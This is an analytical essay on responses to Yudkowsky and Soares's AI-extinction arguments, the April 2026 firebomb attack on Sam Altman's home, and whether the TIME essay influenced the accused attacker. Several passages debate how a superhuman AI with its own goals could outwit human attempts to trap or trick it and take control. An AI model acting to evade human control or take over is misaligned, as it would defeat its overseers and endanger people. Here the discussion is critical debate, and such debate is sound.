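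The science writer Adam Becker, reviewing the book for the Atlantic, called the two men earnest and wrote that, unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, "they are not grifters. They are just wrong". He thought they had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. His review conflicts with Weiss-Blatt's suspicion that Yudkowsky was selling panic but supports her complaint that Yudkowsky offered no evidence.

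Reason's reviewer called the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" but mostly discussed the danger itself. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objected that this definition assumes what they need to prove, because a system can predict without steering. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can forecast a traffic jam but cannot clear one. According to the reviewer, language models only predict text, and the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans are ordinary software that people can read.

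The distinction is sound, but the account of AI agents is flawed. In a typical agent, the language model decides what to do next, and the ordinary software mostly passes the model's commands to a browser or another program. Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that she asked an AI to modify a computer game and it did so flawlessly on the first try.

The reviewer had a better argument against premise 3, which says that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever anyone does to them, and even a very fast computer cannot calculate some of those reactions in advance. An AI that tried to steer civilisation would therefore meet many of the surprises that make human plans fail. Douthat had made a similar point about forecasting the war in Syria. Both arguments apply less to an AI that only wanted people out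 of the way than to one that wanted to govern them.

Piper, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years, wrote that the only question worth her readers' time was whether the book was right. She found that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for three of their premises and mostly assume two others.

| Premise, as Piper put it | Nearest premise in the TIME essay | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to | 3 (it would win) | Right |
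| It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect | 2 (nobody can make it care) | Uncertain, before and after reading |
| All existing plans to prevent this are doomed | 2 and 5 (decades of work) | Not proved, though rushing ahead is "insane" |
| Nobody can soon build such an AI without giving it long-term goals (assumed) | None | Barely argued |
| Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense (assumed) | 1 and 4 (no clear warning, no second try) | Not proved |

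In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky assumed without argument that a superhuman AI would pursue goals of its own. Piper thought most of the intelligent disagreement with him was about this assumption, because many people picture a much better ChatGPT that helps cure cancer and has no goals of its own. That picture did not reassure her much, since the companies say they intend to build something more independent.

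To defend premise 3, Piper drew on her experience as a parent. Small children try to deceive one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other. A five-year-old is astonished when an adult works out who spilled the superglue. Piper thought human plans to trap or trick a superintelligence were about as promising as a kindergarten's plan to steal cookies. The comparison explains well why people could not outwit such an AI, but it is less helpful on how the AI would take control, because parents already have the money, the car keys and the house, whereas an AI would start in a world where people have them.

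The book drew more argument about the premises than the essay had. In 2023 hardly any opinion writer gave a reason to doubt the claim that nobody can make a superhuman AI care about people. In 2025 Piper weighed that claim at length, Reason's reviewer disputed the assumption that such an AI would have goals at all, and the founders of Mechanize published their technical critique in November. The book was longer, so critics had more to answer. Book reviewers also have to assess an argument, while a columnist responding to the news can pick out the most startling sentence.

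Reason's reviewer wrote that talk of inevitable extinction "risks inviting acts of terrorism". The review mentions a two-sentence footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that violence would be ineffective "even if you feel desperate".

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but injuring nobody. At about 5 a.m., a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. The FBI's account is in Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement of the agent who sought the arrest warrant.

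Moreno-Gama also had a three-part document and appears to have emailed a version of it to people at his former college that day. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

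Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which federal law classifies as one. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (2026), said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. He has pleaded not guilty to separate state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Maxwell (2026) reported in June in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

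His lawyers dispute the prosecutors' version of events. In April they said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking treatment instead of prosecution for now. No jury had yet considered any of these claims, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

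On the Sunday after the firebombing, police arrested two other people following reported gunfire at the house. Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI, but the motive for the gunfire was unknown. The gunfire may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction, or with AI at all. Most Americans are pessimistic about AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed this mainly to concerns more immediate than extinction, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

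### Commentators who blamed the warnings

Dossier's commentary *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published within days of the attack, named both the TIME essay and the book. The writer asked why people who believe that extinction is coming would limit themselves to "strongly worded op-eds". The writer argued that a large enough danger will justify anything to a person who judges acts only by their consequences, and that the movement's condemnations of violence do not remove this "logical trap". Solana had argued similarly in 2023 that a sincere believer would plant bombs, though Dossier's writer accepted that the condemnations seemed sincere.

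The writer also counted the gunfire as a second attack in the same campaign. The headline refers to the movement's "followers", in the plural, acting on its ideas, but only Moreno-Gama had a known connection to the movement, and it was loose. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, said he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no other involvement.

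Garry's List, another commentary site, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology" and reported that the accused man had held six "community roles" within PauseAI. PauseAI told Lozano and Oyekanmi that he had no role in the group (*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account, which is not evidence that he worked for PauseAI or had any influence there.

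John Alioto made a milder case in his debate with Liron Shapira. He did not blame Yudkowsky for the attack, but he argued that people who can trace a path from today's chatbots to the end of the world should be able to trace the much shorter path from an article about airstrikes to a firebomb. He thought Yudkowsky should have raised military force with presidents in private. He told Shapira that readers could misinterpret "violent rhetoric" in a magazine, and that this "has actually occurred". Alioto gave a reason to fear such a misreading, but no evidence that one had happened, since he did not show that Moreno-Gama had read the article.

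Alioto recommended the astronomer Carl Sagan as a model. Sagan campaigned peacefully against nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpile has since fallen from more than 60,000 warheads to about 12,000. Alioto contrasted him with the Weather Underground, the radical group that bombed the US Capitol in 1971, though it was protesting the war in Indochina, not nuclear weapons. Sagan was patient but blunt. In 1983 he co-wrote a scientific paper warning that a large nuclear war might cause human extinction. If he was a responsible campaigner, then telling the public that everyone might die is not irresponsible in itself, and Alioto's complaint must be about the airstrikes.

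Other commentators pointed out that Altman had issued the same warning. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The columnist Matt Muir quoted another remark from that year, in which Altman said AI would probably destroy the world but people would build "great companies" first. Muir concluded that Altman had consistently promoted doomsday scenarios. Anyone who blames the attack on the belief that AI threatens human extinction therefore has to count Altman among the people who spread that belief. To blame Yudkowsky in particular, a critic has to point to something that he said and Altman did not, such as the sentence about the airstrike.

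Within hours of the attack, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

Yudkowsky replied to his accusers soon after the attack in a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He repeated his distinction between lawful and unlawful force and gave a new reason for it. He argued that people in a well-run country can predict the state's violence and avoid it by following rules they can learn, but nobody can predict or avoid a stranger's firebomb that way. He wanted Altman to fear the law if he tried to build a superintelligence, and otherwise to have no fear of violence, "nor fire in the night".

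Yudkowsky spent most of the essay arguing that an attack could not work. A ban has to be effective everywhere, he wrote, because a superhuman AI built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to close it, his employers would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips. He compared violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would do nothing for the child however desperate the parent was.

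This answers Dossier's question about what believers should do if democratic politics fails. Even someone who judges acts only by their consequences would have no reason to commit murder, because on Yudkowsky's account it has no good consequences. But he also wrote that closing 5 percent of AI research would mean that everyone dies "after slightly more time", and a reader who values every extra month might think even that small delay worth a crime. One commenter on the essay noticed the difference between saying that violence does not help at all and saying that it helps less than peaceful methods do.

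Yudkowsky's other practical argument, that peaceful movements achieve their aims more often, partly closes that gap. He said statistics supported this but gave no figures. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Most of the campaigns sought to bring down a government or end an occupation, so they are an imperfect guide to a dispute about technology.

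Experiments on public sympathy are a closer match. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read about violent or peaceful protests and rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest raised support by a modest amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that peaceful protest helps a cause is therefore stronger than the evidence that violence damages it.

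None of this rules out violence on principle. When people on Twitter asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, he said he had not claimed that, and linked to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it he argues that people easily persuade themselves that a harmful act serves the greater good, so they should obey the rule against it even when they seem to have found an exception. He needs a prohibition of this kind. It is hard to reconcile with his answer about secretly bombing the Wuhan laboratory, but it is a better guide for a frightened reader.

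Yudkowsky also defended the wording of the TIME essay. He said the magazine had given him one day to write it, and he thought he had phrased the airstrike sentence carefully enough to be understood even if quoted out of context. He accused opponents of lying when they wrote that he had called for "bombing datacenters". That accusation is too harsh, since an airstrike is a bombing, but the phrase is misleading, mainly because it leaves out that a government would order the strike.

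Yudkowsky had more reason to object to critics who said he wanted to "nuke" datacenters, because the essay does not propose that. But when he called that quotation a fabrication too, a commenter reminded him that before writing for TIME he had imagined, off the cuff, a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had already said that he did not remember the remark, and had recanted and apologised for it. Some of the people who believed he wanted nuclear strikes may have been remembering that earlier remark.

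### Did the essay influence the attacker?

The public evidence does not establish that Moreno-Gama knew the TIME essay. To show that the essay caused the attack, someone would also need evidence that he knew it before he decided to act, that he took it as a reason for private violence, and that he would not have acted without it.

Villalobos mentions no author, book or article that influenced the suspect, but the agent also says that the complaint leaves out some known facts, so this omission proves little. Other sources connect the suspect to Yudkowsky's later work. Garry's List reports that he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to other PauseAI users four months before the attack. Longview Investigations says that journalists from the podcast The Last Invention interviewed him in January 2026 about his fear of extinction. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, an automated summary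 that misspells his name, lists Yudkowsky, Soares and two other campaigners, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, among the people who shaped his views. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, says that his posts cited both Yudkowsky and Elon Musk.

These are weak sources, but together they make it likely that Yudkowsky contributed to Moreno-Gama's belief in extinction. They don't show that Moreno-Gama had read the TIME essay, which was published when he was about 17. The podcast includes a line from the essay about people being made of atoms that an AI can use for something else. That isn't proof that he read it, because Yudkowsky had published a version of the line in 2008 and many others have repeated it.

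A calculation with invented numbers shows which discoveries would matter. Suppose that, before looking at his reading, an investigator gives a 10 percent chance that the essay moved him to act and a 90 percent chance that it did not. The investigator then asks how likely each discovery would be in either case, and revises the 10 percent using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the discovery if the essay moved him ÷ chance if it did not).

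| Discovery | Chance if the essay moved him | Chance if it did not | Revised probability that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| He admired Yudkowsky | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| He cited the airstrike sentence as his justification | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| He never mentioned that sentence in any of his writings | 70% | 99% | 7% |

Admiration for Yudkowsky is weak evidence that the essay influenced the suspect, because nearly everyone who spends years in forums about AI extinction comes across him. A citation of the essay's sentence about airstrikes would be much stronger evidence. Investigators who have the suspect's complete writings could look for one.

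There is better evidence that Moreno-Gama got the idea of attacking an executive from the 2024 killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to KRDO, he talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the podcast's hosts, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of the murder. That killing had nothing to do with AI, and it resembles the attack on Altman much more closely than an airstrike by an alliance of governments does. Moreno-Gama's username, Butlerian Jihad, refers to a holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

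Other explanations for the attack are possible. A long New Yorker investigation of Altman, published a few days before the attack, is unlikely to have given Moreno-Gama the idea, because Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier post linked to him, dated 3 December 2025, that reads "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and considered whether he had an accomplice. If his lawyers are right about psychosis, he may have drawn conclusions from his reading that hardly any other reader would.

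If he was ill, he could still have been influenced by something he read, since a delusion has to get its content from somewhere, but it would be harder to attribute that influence to one text. The essay might also have affected him indirectly by making extinction a common subject in the forums he later joined, but Hinton's resignation and the statement that Altman signed also helped make it common there.

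### Did Solana's warning come true?

Solana ended his 2023 column by telling people like Yudkowsky that they were going to get someone killed. Nobody died in the attack on Altman's home, but if the allegations are true, a man who feared extinction by AI travelled from Texas to commit murder. Solana deserves credit for seeing that danger three years ahead, including from anyone who dismissed his warning as a smear. If he meant that the essay's sentence about airstrikes would lead to a killing, that is unconfirmed. He gave no date and didn't say what kind of attack he expected, so almost any violence by a frightened person would have seemed to prove him right.

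His theory that people who sincerely expected extinction would turn to violence was less accurate. The April 2023 YouGov poll implies that roughly 120 million American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life. Most of them were probably less certain than Yudkowsky, but thousands of committed campaigners have spent years writing, lobbying and marching. When Moreno-Gama posted that it was time to act, a PauseAI moderator immediately warned him that advocating violence would get him banned, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

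In the document that police found, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had to carry out an attack himself because, if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "show that I am fully sincere in my message". Yudkowsky has never said that violence proves sincerity. Solana came close when he wrote that the only opponents of abortion he believed were those who planted bombs, and Yudkowsky complained in 2026 that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting worried people for not being violent. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama read Solana's column, so the resemblance between their reasoning does not make Solana responsible for the attack, and critics who blame the TIME essay because the attacker shared Yudkowsky's fear are also relying on a resemblance.
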